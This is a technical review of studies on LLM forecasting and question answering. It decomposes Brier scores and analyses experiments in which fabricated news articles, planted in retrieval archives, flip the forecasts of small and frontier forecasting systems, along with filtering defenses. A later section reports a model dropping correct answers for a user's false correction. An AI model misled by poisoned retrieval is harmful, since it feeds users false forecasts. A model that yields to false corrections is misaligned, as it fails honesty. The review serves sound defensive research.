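Newer models can differ more in calibration than in resolution. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search news and web pages from before that date. GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of 0.173 and an ECE of 0.058, compared with 0.181 and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5.

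Wang and colleagues do not report Murphy's terms, but REL is at least the square of ECE when both use the same bins. If each model's calibration error were the same size in every bin, REL would be about 0.003 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.012 for Claude Opus 5.5. That difference would explain the whole gap between their Brier scores, and their resolution would be about equal. Errors that vary across bins could change this result.

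*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a Qwen3 model ranked true cases above false ones more often than chance, but had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%, mainly because they were poorly calibrated. Rescaling their probabilities corrected most of the miscalibration. In models the researchers trained for the task, calibration carried over to new scientific fields but discrimination did not.

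Access to news improved the Brier score of all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, but not always their calibration. For the small model Qwen3.6-35B, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.233 while ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139, so the gain probably came from better resolution.

Ordinary news also misled the models on some questions. Searching moved the models' average Brier score from worse than a constant 50% forecast to better on 41 questions, but from better to worse on 11. In the cases Wang and colleagues traced, several models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date circulating on social media, than to a newer official statement.

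## Fabricated news and three small forecasting models

Lu and Zhang gave the same forecasters both genuine and fabricated news on the same 500 questions, so the harm from each can be compared. The questions come from *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites, with priority given to actively traded questions. All 500 had known outcomes, and 15% of the events happened. UNC is therefore 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 for every forecaster, with or without an attack.

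Each forecaster searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles, limited to those that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. It wrote search queries, retrieved the 20 closest articles, rated their relevance from 1 to 6, discarded the low-rated ones and summarized the rest. It then made five forecasts and reported the median. Lu and Zhang built three versions:

- The plain Qwen forecaster used a model with 7 billion parameters and kept up to ten articles with a rating of at least 4.
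- The cautious Qwen forecaster used the same model but kept at most five articles, with a rating of at least 5. Its instructions also told it to rely on base rates and to distrust speculative reports.
- The Hermes forecaster used a model with 8 billion parameters from a different family, with the plain forecaster's settings.

### Genuine news made the forecasts too high

| Forecaster | News | Average forecast | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
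|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen | none | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.183 | 0.707 |
| Plain Qwen | genuine | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.722 |
| Cautious Qwen | genuine | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.242 | 0.744 |
| Hermes | none | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.270 | 0.719 |
| Hermes | genuine | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.750 |

Genuine news slightly improved the ranking of events but made calibration much worse. For the plain Qwen forecaster, AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.722 while ECE nearly doubled. Only about 75 of the events happened, so the gain in AUROC could easily be chance, but the increase in ECE is far too large to be. Every forecaster in the table had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 15%, which would score 0.1275. Market prices on the same questions scored 0.074.

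In each row, ECE is almost exactly the average forecast minus the base rate. This happens only if the forecasts are too high in nearly every bin, since misses in opposite directions would raise ECE without raising the average. The Brier score is the average squared error, which equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. When the plain Qwen forecaster gained access to news, its average error rose from 0.18 to 0.34. The square of the average error therefore rose by 0.08, about nine tenths of the 0.091 increase in the Brier score. Subtracting the average error from every forecast would remove this part of the loss without changing the forecasts' ranking.

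Lu and Zhang found that the average forecast rose with the number of articles retrieved, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. Journalists presumably write more about signs that an event might happen than about the absence of such signs, so a model that treats coverage as evidence will lean towards yes.

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, found a similar bias on 65 prediction markets about whether one side would take a particular place in Ukraine by a given date. English-language coverage raised three models' forecasts from an average of 2.0 percentage points above the market price to 3.4. Judged against later market prices, these upward shifts were wrong 64% to 72% of the time. A fourth model, whose training data included the outcomes, was wrong just as often, so Khandoga and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the coverage.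 The same coverage did not worsen forecasts in this way on questions about diplomacy.

The effect of news varies by subject in larger models too. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models, including GPT-5, up to ten news excerpts per question. GPT-5's ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.14 on finance but rose from 0.23 to 0.30 on technology. Each subject had only 25 questions, so changes of this size may be noise. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment changed more, dropping from 68% to 40%. Karkar and Chopra also describe a model that correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by a deadline, then reversed its prediction after reading headlines that called such a rise likely.

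### Adding fabricated articles

A language model wrote plausible news articles that supported a chosen answer to each question, and Lu and Zhang added them to their own copy of the archive. This simulates an attacker who can publish articles but cannot see or change the forecaster.

When the plain Qwen forecaster had put the probability of yes below 50%, one fabricated article supporting yes raised it above 50% in 56% of cases. Five articles did so in 74% of cases, and ten in 89%. Some of these forecasts would have crossed 50% anyway. When Lu and Zhang ran the same forecaster twice on genuine news, 12% of its forecasts crossed 50% between the two runs.

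Adding any relevant article might change a forecast, so a control added five articles per question that gave equal weight to developments on both sides. These balanced articles moved 30% of the plain forecaster's low forecasts above 50%, compared with 74% for the five one-sided articles. The slant therefore accounts for about 44 percentage points of the 74%.

This control probably makes the attack look weaker than it was, because the balanced articles were fabricated too. One question was whether Tether, the company behind a widely used digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025. The balanced article reported that two regulators had issued subpoenas and that the company had fallen nearly $1 billion short of its required reserves. A reader who believed this would have good reason to raise the forecast. Subtracting the control therefore removes some of the effect of false news along with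 the effect of extra text.

On the same question, five one-sided fabricated articles raised the plain forecaster's probability that Tether would become insolvent from 15% to 95%. Tether did not become insolvent, so the squared error rose from 0.0225 to 0.9025. The forecaster's reasoning cited the articles as confirmed developments and explicitly discounted the base rate.

An article's supposed publisher made almost no difference to the forecasters. The average shift was 0.215 when the articles named major news agencies as their source and 0.212 when they named obscure sites. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence, genuine or not. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reached the same conclusion about a different forecaster with 8 billion parameters, which adopted the claim of a single misleading article on about 84% of 489 questions. Zhang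 and Stadie report that their results on frontier models agree with Lu and Zhang's.

### How much of the damage is miscalibration

The attack on the cautious Qwen forecaster used five articles per question, all opposing the forecast it had made from genuine news. The forecaster's Brier score rose from 0.184 to 0.372, compared with 0.227 after five balanced articles. Lu and Zhang do not report ECE or AUROC after the attack, but their figures limit how much of the increase each of Murphy's terms can account for. The limits and estimates that follow are this report's calculations from their published numbers.

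By Murphy's identity, REL − RES is the Brier score minus UNC:

before the attack: 0.184 − 0.1275 = 0.0565

after the attack: 0.372 − 0.1275 = 0.2445

The difference is 0.188, and it must come from higher REL, lower RES or both. RES cannot be negative or exceed UNC, which is 0.1275, so it fell by at most 0.1275. REL therefore rose by at least 0.188 − 0.1275 = 0.0605, which means miscalibration accounts for at least 32% of the difference. This minimum holds for any distribution of forecasts, provided that each bin contains only identical forecasts.

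The true share is almost certainly much higher, because a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.744 is nowhere near perfect resolution. One way to estimate its RES is to assume that the scores for events that happened and for events that did not follow two normal curves of equal width. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is then

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.744) ≈ 0.93

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With a base rate of 15%, this distance determines the true chance of the event at every score. RES is the variance of those chances, since it equals the variance of the forecasts after perfect recalibration, as *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* proves. The result is about 0.015. If that is all the resolution the forecaster had to lose, REL rose by at least 0.173, and miscalibration accounts for at least 92% of the damage.

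The estimate depends on the shape of the curves. Suppose instead that the forecaster identified with certainty 49% of the events that happened and could not tell the remaining cases apart. Its AUROC would also be 0.744, but its RES would be 0.057, and the minimum share for miscalibration would fall to about 70%. A small language model is unlikely to be that good on half the events and useless on the rest.

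Recalibration could recover most of the points the forecaster lost, but it could not restore lost resolution. With perfect recalibration, the clean forecaster would score about 0.113 under the normal-curve estimate. The attacked forecaster would score 0.1275 at worst, because recalibration could always replace its forecasts with a constant 15%, which would not distinguish one question from another. Little of the damage counts as lost resolution because the forecaster had little resolution to begin with.

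Fully reversed forecasts count as miscalibrated under Murphy's decomposition, as in the constructed case, so a high share for miscalibration does not mean that the ranking survived. The attack pushed every forecast away from its original side, so AUROC may well have fallen below 0.5.

The estimate also applies only when every question is attacked. If the same attack reached a random 5% of questions, the Brier score would rise by only 0.05 × 0.188 = 0.0094. That is less than the estimated RES of 0.015, so lost resolution could account for the whole increase. If the attack reaches fewer than about 8% of questions, the calculation no longer shows that there must be any miscalibration.

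### Attacks that improve the Brier score

Lu and Zhang also ran attacks that pushed every forecast in the same direction. With five articles supporting "no", the plain Qwen forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.217. The score improved because the forecasts averaged 49% when only 15% of the events happened, so lowering the forecasts moved most of them closer to the truth.

The split into average error and variance shows how much of each change comes from this. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

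| Forecaster | Articles support | Change in average forecast | Brier before and after | Change in Brier | Part due to the change in average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen | yes | +0.215 | 0.250, 0.451 | +0.201 | +0.19 |
| Plain Qwen | no | −0.097 | 0.250, 0.217 | −0.033 | −0.06 |
| Cautious Qwen | yes | +0.290 | 0.184, 0.432 | +0.248 | +0.22 |
| Cautious Qwen | no | −0.077 | 0.184, 0.177 | −0.007 | −0.03 |
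| Hermes | yes | +0.157 | 0.226, 0.367 | +0.141 | +0.13 |

If the articles supporting "no" had lowered all of the plain forecaster's forecasts by the same 0.097, its score would have improved by nearly 0.06. It improved by only about half as much because the variance of its errors increased by about 0.02. The cautious forecaster's error variance also increased by about 0.02, which nearly cancelled the benefit of its lower average forecast. The published figures are not enough to determine whether these increases came from weaker ranking or from more extreme forecasts.

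The fabricated articles made forecasts worse for the events that happened. One question asked whether the director Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*. The plain forecaster gave a probability of 95%, and the fabricated articles reduced it to 15%. The film was related to *Dune*, so the squared error rose from 0.0025 to 0.7225. Such cases hardly affect the average when 85% of the events do not happen, but they are the ones that would matter to an attacker who wants to hide a coming event.

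The forecaster's Brier score improved even though the articles supporting no had moved 62% of its opposing forecasts to the attacker's side. Articles supporting yes made the score much worse, but this overstates how far they moved the forecasts, because they added to an existing bias. After subtracting the effect of the balanced articles, the attacks moved the plain forecaster by 0.179 towards yes and 0.133 towards no, a much smaller difference than the one between their scores.

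### Why the better-calibrated forecaster moved more

The cautious Qwen forecaster, which was instructed to be skeptical, had a lower ECE on genuine news than the plain one (0.242 against 0.343). Yet five articles supporting yes moved its forecasts further, by 0.221 compared with 0.179, after subtracting the effect of the balanced articles. Slightly more of its opposing forecasts crossed 50% (77% against 74%), but the difference is within the margin of error.

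Lu and Zhang attribute this to the stricter relevance filter. A fabricated article written about a question is more relevant to it than most genuine news, and the forecasters rated fabricated articles 5.8 on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. Raising the required rating therefore removed mostly genuine articles. On average, 4.1 of the ten articles the plain forecaster could keep were fabricated, compared with 3.7 of five for the cautious forecaster, so fabricated news made up a much larger share of what the cautious forecaster read. Advice to distrust reports from a single source would not have helped much either, because five fabricated articles can appear to confirm one another.

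The comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, since the two forecasters also had different instructions and started from different forecasts. The starting point explains part of the result. With balanced articles, the cautious forecaster averaged 0.46 and the plain one about 0.53, so the cautious one had more room to rise. Articles supporting yes moved the cautious forecaster 41% of the way to 1 and the plain one 38%, a small difference. But articles supporting no moved the cautious forecaster 32% of the way to 0 and the plain one 25%, so the starting point cannot explain the whole result. Even the balanced articles raised the cautious forecaster's average about twice as much, by 0.070 compared with 0.036. This fits the idea that any added article has more influence when there are fewer genuine ones around it.

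The plain forecaster's shift towards yes reached 0.39 on questions where at least three quarters of the articles it kept were fabricated. That pattern could partly reflect the questions themselves, because the model may also know little about events with little genuine coverage.

Experiments that directly set the proportion of misleading text avoid this problem. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o three passages on each of 74 factual questions that it could answer correctly without them. It no longer gave its correct answer on 38% of the questions when none of the passages were misleading, 42% when one was, 46% when two were, and 57% when all three were. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) found that four models' answers shifted further towards one side of a debate as the concentration of one-sided documents rose, even though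 the documents were factually correct.

Lu and Zhang also tried making a separate forecast from each article, plus one from no articles, and taking the median. A single fabricated article then moved the plain forecaster by only 0.028, compared with 0.13 when it read all the articles together, and five moved it by 0.132 instead of 0.215. The method also improved its Brier score on genuine news from 0.250 to 0.222, because forecasts rose less with the number of articles. The cautious forecaster's settings, by contrast, improved the score on genuine news but not the resistance to fabricated articles.

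## One fabricated article and frontier forecasting systems

Lu and Zhang's forecasters were small open models, and larger models might be less easily misled by false news. Zhang and Stadie tested this with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. Their attacker knows the forecasting question but has no access to the forecaster, and publishes one news article about an invented event.

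The forecaster answered two sets of questions from 2026. For 183 stock questions, it predicted a percentage return over one or five days, and the sign of the prediction was its direction. For 308 questions about sports, politics and economics from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it gave a probability, and the direction was whether that probability was above or below 50%.

One question was how Disney's shares would move in the five days after 26 June. Eight forecasts by Grok 4.20 averaged +1.4%, and seven were positive. After the system found a fabricated article about a surprise $2.5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission, the forecasts averaged −2.4%, and seven of the eight were negative.

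### Reading the article

An attack succeeds only if the forecaster retrieves the article and is then misled by it. Zhang and Stadie isolated the second step by placing the article first among the five passages the forecaster read.

| | Stock questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts that moved to the article's side | 82% | 74% |
| Opposing forecasts that changed sides without the article | 17% | 5% |
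| Agreeing forecasts that stayed on the article's side | 90% | 95% |
| Decisions changed by the fabricated article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed by a genuine article in the same position | 22% | 17% |

The 17% comes from running the same forecaster twice on genuine news. It is fairly high because many stock forecasts are close to zero and easily change sign. The 5% comes from runs in which the market forecaster searched for news but did not find the article.

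The last two rows count decisions that changed in any direction, because a genuine article has no attacker pushing for a particular one. For stocks, a decision is "up", "down" or "no call", where "no call" means the predicted move is too small to act on. A genuine article changed about a third as many decisions as the fabricated one, so the effect does not come only from adding a new document.

The control does not show that the models treat false news as more reliable than true news. It used genuine articles that the forecaster had not retrieved, and most presumably reported something less dramatic than a multibillion-dollar fine. A forecaster should also change its forecast when given a report of a real fine that large.

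Every model reversed most of the forecasts that opposed the article, with rates ranging from 75% to 97% on stocks and from 73% to 77% on the market questions. The subject mattered more on the market questions, where the models reversed 88% of opposing forecasts about politics but only 51% of those about sports.

### Finding the article

Zhang and Stadie then added the article to an archive of genuine news and let the forecasters search for themselves. Four simple forecasters, each with a different search method, found it in 2% to 4% of runs. A fifth, which combined keyword search with search by meaning, found it in 15%.

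They also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. In the first, several agents search the news and a supervisor reconciles their forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that this system matched human superforecasters on ForecastBench. The second, from xAI, gives the company's Grok model the question and some search tools and averages eight forecasts, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 xAI's entries were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

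The rebuilt systems found the fabricated article far more often than the simple ones did. On 60 stock questions, at least one of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents found it in 88% of runs, and at least one of the eight Grok forecasts found it in 90%, compared with 17% for the best simple forecaster. Ten agents that each write several queries will together find most of what the archive holds on a subject, including any article an attacker has added.

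Reading more also weakened the fabricated article's effect. An agent in the larger systems read about 22 passages, while the simple forecasters read five. When Zhang and Stadie placed the article in the search results, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing forecasts and the Grok system reversed 60%, compared with 80% for the simple forecasters running the same three models. But this protection depended on the model. When the two systems ran Grok 4.20, they reversed 96% and 93% of opposing forecasts, about the same rate as when Grok made a single forecast.

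When they had to find the article themselves, the AIA Forecaster and the best simple forecaster both reversed 33% of opposing forecasts, but for different reasons. The simple forecaster reversed 76% when it found the article and 20% when it did not. It found the article in 17% of runs, so those rates imply an overall rate of 0.17 × 76% + 0.83 × 20%, or about 30%, and more than half of these reversals come from runs in which it never saw the article. The AIA Forecaster saw the article in most runs, so most of its reversals were real effects of the attack.

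The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, while the vendors' own systems search the live web, where an article competes with many more sources. The 88% and 90% figures may therefore be too high for real use. But a larger archive alone offers little protection, since Lu and Zhang's planted articles usually reached the search results in an archive of 17.4 million.

### Whose discrimination the forecast has

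On the stock questions, average accuracy hardly changed when the forecasters read the fabricated article. In the table, an article is "right" if the stock moved in the direction it argued for, even though every event in the article was fictional.

| Stock questions | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| 87 where the article was wrong | 50% | 15% |
| 96 where the article was right | 46% | 86% |

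The four-point change in the first row is within the margin of error. The changes in the other two rows almost cancel out because the attacker had to write before the outcome was known and was right about half the time.

The forecasts agreed with the article 86% of the time when it was right and about 85% of the time when it was wrong, which left them 15% accurate when it was wrong. A forecaster using its own judgment would follow right articles more often than wrong ones, and these forecasters hardly did. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the forecaster is now right as often as the attacker's article is.

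Murphy's terms make this more exact. Suppose half of the events happen, and a forecaster always takes the article's side, stating 80% when the article argues for yes and 20% when it argues for no. If the articles are right a share h of the time in each pile, then

REL = (0.8 − h)²

RES = (h − 0.5)²

Resolution now depends only on how well the attacker predicts the events. At the attacker's actual hit rate of 52%, RES is below 0.001.

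On the stock questions, the forecasters had almost no discrimination of their own for the article to replace. Their clean forecasts agreed with the article's direction 46% of the time when that direction was right and 50% when it was wrong, a gap of −4 points. After the attack, the gap was +1. Zhang and Stadie repeated the test on 37 stocks from ForecastBench, each at two time horizons, and found a gap of 10 points before the attack and 14 after. With samples of this size, these differences cannot be distinguished from chance, and neither set shows the forecasters losing skill they had before.

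Other studies find that language models predict stocks poorly. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (not the Murphy who decomposed the Brier score), compared several leading systems on ForecastBench and found that all of them performed at chance on stock prices. His own system had a Brier score of about 0.25 on these questions, the same as always forecasting 50%. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models as stock traders in 91 simulations. Their picks did barely better than random stocks from the same sector on the same day, with an average percentile rank of 54, compared with 50 for no skill. The models mostly bought the stocks with the most positive news, but scores of how positive the news was had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days. In tests with two of the models, the agents earned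 as much without any headlines.

The effect of the attack on the stock questions was therefore closer to miscalibration. Forecasters who cannot tell which way a stock will move should predict small moves, and the clean forecasters mostly did. On a subset of 41 questions, 68% of their forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 30% after one fabricated article. The forecasts became much bolder, but overall accuracy stayed near 50%.

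The same change in a yes-or-no forecaster would raise only REL. If the constant 50% forecaster instead follows articles that are right half the time and states 80% or 20%, its Brier score rises from 0.25 to 0.34, and the whole increase is in REL. If the calibrated forecaster followed those articles, the effect would be the same as that of the scrambling attack in the constructed case, where a drop in resolution accounted for half of the added loss.

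This comparison is only an analogy. Zhang and Stadie do not use the Brier score, and a predicted return is not a probability, so their figures cannot be divided into REL and RES. They report that the average absolute error in the predicted return grew by 0.27 percentage points, an increase that directional accuracy does not measure.

Zhang and Stadie also argue that average accuracy cannot reveal the attack, but this is true only if the forecaster was already near chance. A forecaster that is normally right 80% of the time would drop to 50% if it followed articles that are right half the time, and anyone scoring its forecasts would notice.

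The market questions are probably such a case. On ForecastBench, Kevin Murphy's system had a Brier score of 0.026 on these questions, whereas always forecasting the base rate of about 12% would score about 0.11. Much of the system's skill came from the market prices in its prompt, which alone scored 0.034, but its improvement over the base rate still shows that a forecaster can have a lot of resolution to lose on such questions.

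Zhang and Stadie's attacker also argued against the market price on nearly all of their market questions, so the attacker was probably wrong more often than right. They report accuracy only for stocks, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for the market questions. About 67% of clean market forecasts opposed the article, and 74% of those switched to its side. Of the remaining 33%, 95% stayed on the article's side, so about 81% of all attacked forecasts ended up there. If the side the market favored won three quarters of the time, the attacked forecaster would be right about 35% of the time.

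### Two articles that contradict each other

Zhang and Stadie also tested an attacker who wants the forecaster to be too unsure to act. For each of 41 stock questions, they wrote a second fabricated article arguing for the opposite direction and showed the forecaster both articles.

| What the forecaster read | Forecasts on the first article's side | Forecasts too small to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine news only | – | 68% |
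| First fabricated article | 86% | 30% |
| Both fabricated articles | 44% | 31% |

Adding the second article changed the direction of many forecasts but did not make the forecasters more cautious. The typical forecast was 1.9 times as large as the one made on genuine news alone. In one case, a forecaster read two invented stories about Texas Instruments, an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple and a $2.3 billion antitrust lawsuit. It predicted +4.0% when the deal came first and −6.5% when the lawsuit came first, compared with +0.6% on genuine news. Order usually mattered less than it did here. Across the 41 questions, coming first gave an article an advantage of about nine percentage points, and which article the forecast followed depended mostly on content.

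The models' written reasons mentioned the contradiction in 83% of the forecasts made with both articles, but none of the 614 sets of reasons hedged on the direction. Forecasts were equally likely to give a decisive number whether or not the reasons mentioned the contradiction.

The prompt may have contributed to this, because it required a numeric answer and asked for only two or three sentences of reasoning. But it also allowed "flat" as a direction, and a number near zero would have been a natural answer to two large and opposite pieces of news. The models had given numbers near zero for most of the same questions when they read only genuine news.

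The AIA Forecaster, which averages its agents' forecasts, was slightly more cautious. With both articles, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 54% for one article and 76% for genuine news. The individual agents still favored one side or the other, but averaging partly cancelled out their disagreements.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between noticing contradictory evidence and handling it safely in other models that read retrieved documents. The gap was wider in larger models. Prompts that told the models to be careful made all of them more aware of contradictions but often worse at handling them.

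### Spotting fabrications

A model that could recognize fabricated articles could discard them before forecasting. Separating fabricated passages from genuine ones is itself a discrimination problem. Zhang and Stadie showed four models 975 passages one at a time, a fifth of them fabricated, and asked whether each was fabricated. The last column gives each model's AUROC on this task, calculated from the rates at which it flagged fabricated and genuine passages.

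| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 0.66 |
| All four | 98% | 46% | 0.76 |

The three models that caught every fabrication also raised the most false alarms, and the one model that missed some fabrications had the best AUROC. Zhang and Stadie attribute the false alarms to the models' training cutoff. A model cannot check an event that happened after its training data ended, so real and invented news both look unfamiliar.

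The models could tell fabricated passages from genuine ones better than these flags suggest. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In that comparison, the fabricated passage must have looked more suspicious than any particular genuine one at least 94% of the time. Much of the problem may therefore be that the models' threshold for suspicion is far too low. The evidence for this is limited, because comparing five passages side by side is easier than judging one alone, and a real forecaster does not know how many of its passages are false.

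False alarms matter more when fabrications are rare. At the pooled rates, about 35% of flagged passages in the test were fabricated. If only one passage in 1,000 were fabricated, about one flag in 470 would be correct.

The forecasters seldom acted on doubts about the fabricated article unless prompted to. When simple forecasters read the article, 95% of their written reasons relied on the invented event and only 6% questioned it. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor did better, noting in 29% of attacked runs that the event had a single source or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor can replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs.

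### What filtering costs on clean days

Zhang and Stadie built a filter from the same question, using the forecasting model to check each passage and dropping those it classified as fabricated. The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles and cut reversals on the stock questions from 74% to 23%, close to the rate without any article. On the ForecastBench stocks, forecasts no longer lost accuracy when the article was wrong.

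The filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and it removed recent news at the highest rate. When Zhang and Stadie added a genuine new article, the filter discarded it 47% of the time. With no attack, adding the filter changed 27% of the forecaster's decisions. Rerunning the forecaster without the filter changed 18%, so about nine percentage points of the change came from the filter. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% stayed large enough and kept the same direction.

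Another defense split the archive into eight parts, made a forecast from each and took the median, so that one article could affect only one forecast. It changed 21% of clean decisions, whereas repeating the eight-forecast system without the split changed 9%. It also weakened the response to genuine new articles by about a third. Together, the two defenses changed 29% of clean decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine passages, but did not stop every attack that Zhang and Stadie tried.

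Neither defense measurably lowered clean accuracy, but accuracy on these questions was already near chance, so removing useful news could hardly have lowered it. Making fewer bold predictions may even have improved the stock forecasts. On questions where the news helps separate likely events from unlikely ones, discarding a third of it could reduce resolution even on the many days without an attack. Zhang and Stadie did not test the filter on their market questions, where that loss would be easier to see.

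## Misleading passages and users in question answering

A misleading retrieved passage or a user who insists on something false can change a model's answer to a factual question as well as its confidence in that answer. UNC therefore no longer cancels when the model rates its own answers.

### Four signals before and after a false correction

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured four confidence signals in the same conversations. In each conversation, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered a TriviaQA question, the user disputed the answer and proposed a plausible false one, and the model answered again. Each signal gave a confidence score for both answers.

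- Stated confidence: the model wrote a confidence next to its answer.
- Answer likelihood: the typical probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. It is the exponential of their average log-probability, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.6.
- True-or-false rating: a further prompt asked the model whether its answer was true or false, and the signal is the probability it gave to "true".
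- Hidden-state probe: Tran trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its first answer was correct, then applied the same classifier to the second answer.

The table covers the 195 questions, out of 200, on which the model gave a readable stated confidence both times.

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
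| Answer likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| True-or-false rating | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.848 | 0.649 |

Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. These figures are about equally far from 50%, so UNC hardly changed (0.242 before and 0.246 after).

Answer likelihood and the probe lost both calibration and discrimination. For likelihood, the right answers that the user persuaded the model to abandon are unlikely to explain the whole drop in AUROC. Across all 200 questions, the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one 30 times and never did the reverse, while 81 answers were wrong both times. If likelihood still ranked right answers above those 81 wrong ones in 85% of pairs, the 30 new errors would have to outrank the remaining right answers in about 97% of pairs to bring AUROC down to 0.63. Likelihood probably also rose on questions that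 the model had wrong from the start. The model may have replaced its own wrong answer with the user's, and words already in the conversation tend to get higher likelihood.

The probe's figures come from questions left out of its training, since its AUROC of 1.000 on the training questions does not show how well it works. When the user only asked the model to answer again, the probe's output rose by an average of 0.32 on answers that stayed wrong. Tran concludes that, in this model, the probe tracks which answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true.

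The true-or-false rating held up much better. On the 30 questions where the model gave up a right answer, the rating fell by an average of 0.85, so it averaged at most about 0.15 afterwards. The model repeated the user's false answer while rating it as very likely false. A developer could have caught many of these errors with one extra prompt, although the rating's ECE of 0.20 means it would still need recalibration.

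### Why the lower ECE of stated confidence is no repair

Stated confidence was far too low both before the attack, when it averaged 28% and accuracy was 59%, and after it, when it averaged 10% and accuracy was 44%. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew slightly, from 31 to 34 percentage points, although ECE was lower after the attack.

ECE could still fall because overconfidence and underconfidence do not cancel in it. Before the attack, an ECE of 0.497 and an average gap of 0.31 imply about 0.40 of underconfidence and 0.09 of overconfidence. After the attack, underconfidence is about 0.36 and overconfidence about 0.02. Most of the improvement therefore came from overconfidence nearly disappearing, as happens when a model states near-zero confidence for almost everything. The ECE of a model that always stated 0% would also improve, from 0.59 to 0.44, purely because the model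 got more questions wrong.

The rise in AUROC from 0.564 to 0.729 is unlikely to be due to chance, since with 195 questions each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. But Tran's results with other messages show that a fall in stated confidence is a poor sign that a user is misleading the model. The table gives the average change in each signal across all 200 questions. Initial accuracy was 59.5%.

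| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Answer likelihood | Probe | True-or-false rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees and asks again | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Disputes, proposes a false answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Disputes, proposes the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

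Stated confidence fell almost as much when the user supplied the right answer as when the user supplied a false one. It also fell when the user agreed. Only the true-or-false rating responded specifically to the false correction.

Tran argues that the proposed answer changes the model's response and that disagreement itself has little effect. This holds for correcting errors, where suggesting the right answer fixed 65 wrong answers and asking again fixed none, but it holds less well for causing them. When a user said the answer seemed wrong without suggesting another, the model abandoned 71 right answers, more than twice as many as when the user disagreed and proposed a false answer. When the user stated a false answer without saying the model was wrong, it abandoned 77.

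Letting the model decline to answer was not a good substitute for a confidence score. Tran gave the model this option after it had answered each question twice. It declined on 94% of the questions it had got wrong both times, but also on 62% of those it had got right both times. Declining therefore has an AUROC of 0.66 for detecting errors.

### How far the pattern holds on other models

Tran measured ECE for all four signals only on this model, this question set and this kind of message. Less complete results for other models suggest that the signals generally disagree, but not always in the same way. Stated confidence fell after all four messages only in Qwen2.5-7B, and it rose after all four in Phi-4.

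When the user simply asked again, likelihood rose in three of the four other models Tran examined, but not in Mistral-7B. The true-or-false rating moved by no more than 0.03 in any of them. The probe's tendency to rise on persistent errors held up on unseen questions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not in the other four models. All of these models are open and small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

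The comparison is also exploratory, because the idea that the signals respond to different parts of a user's message came from looking at the results. Tran had preregistered the prediction that stated confidence would rise under misleading persuasion, but stated confidence fell. The results were inconclusive on a second prediction, that the probe would beat stated confidence at predicting which answers were right after persuasion.

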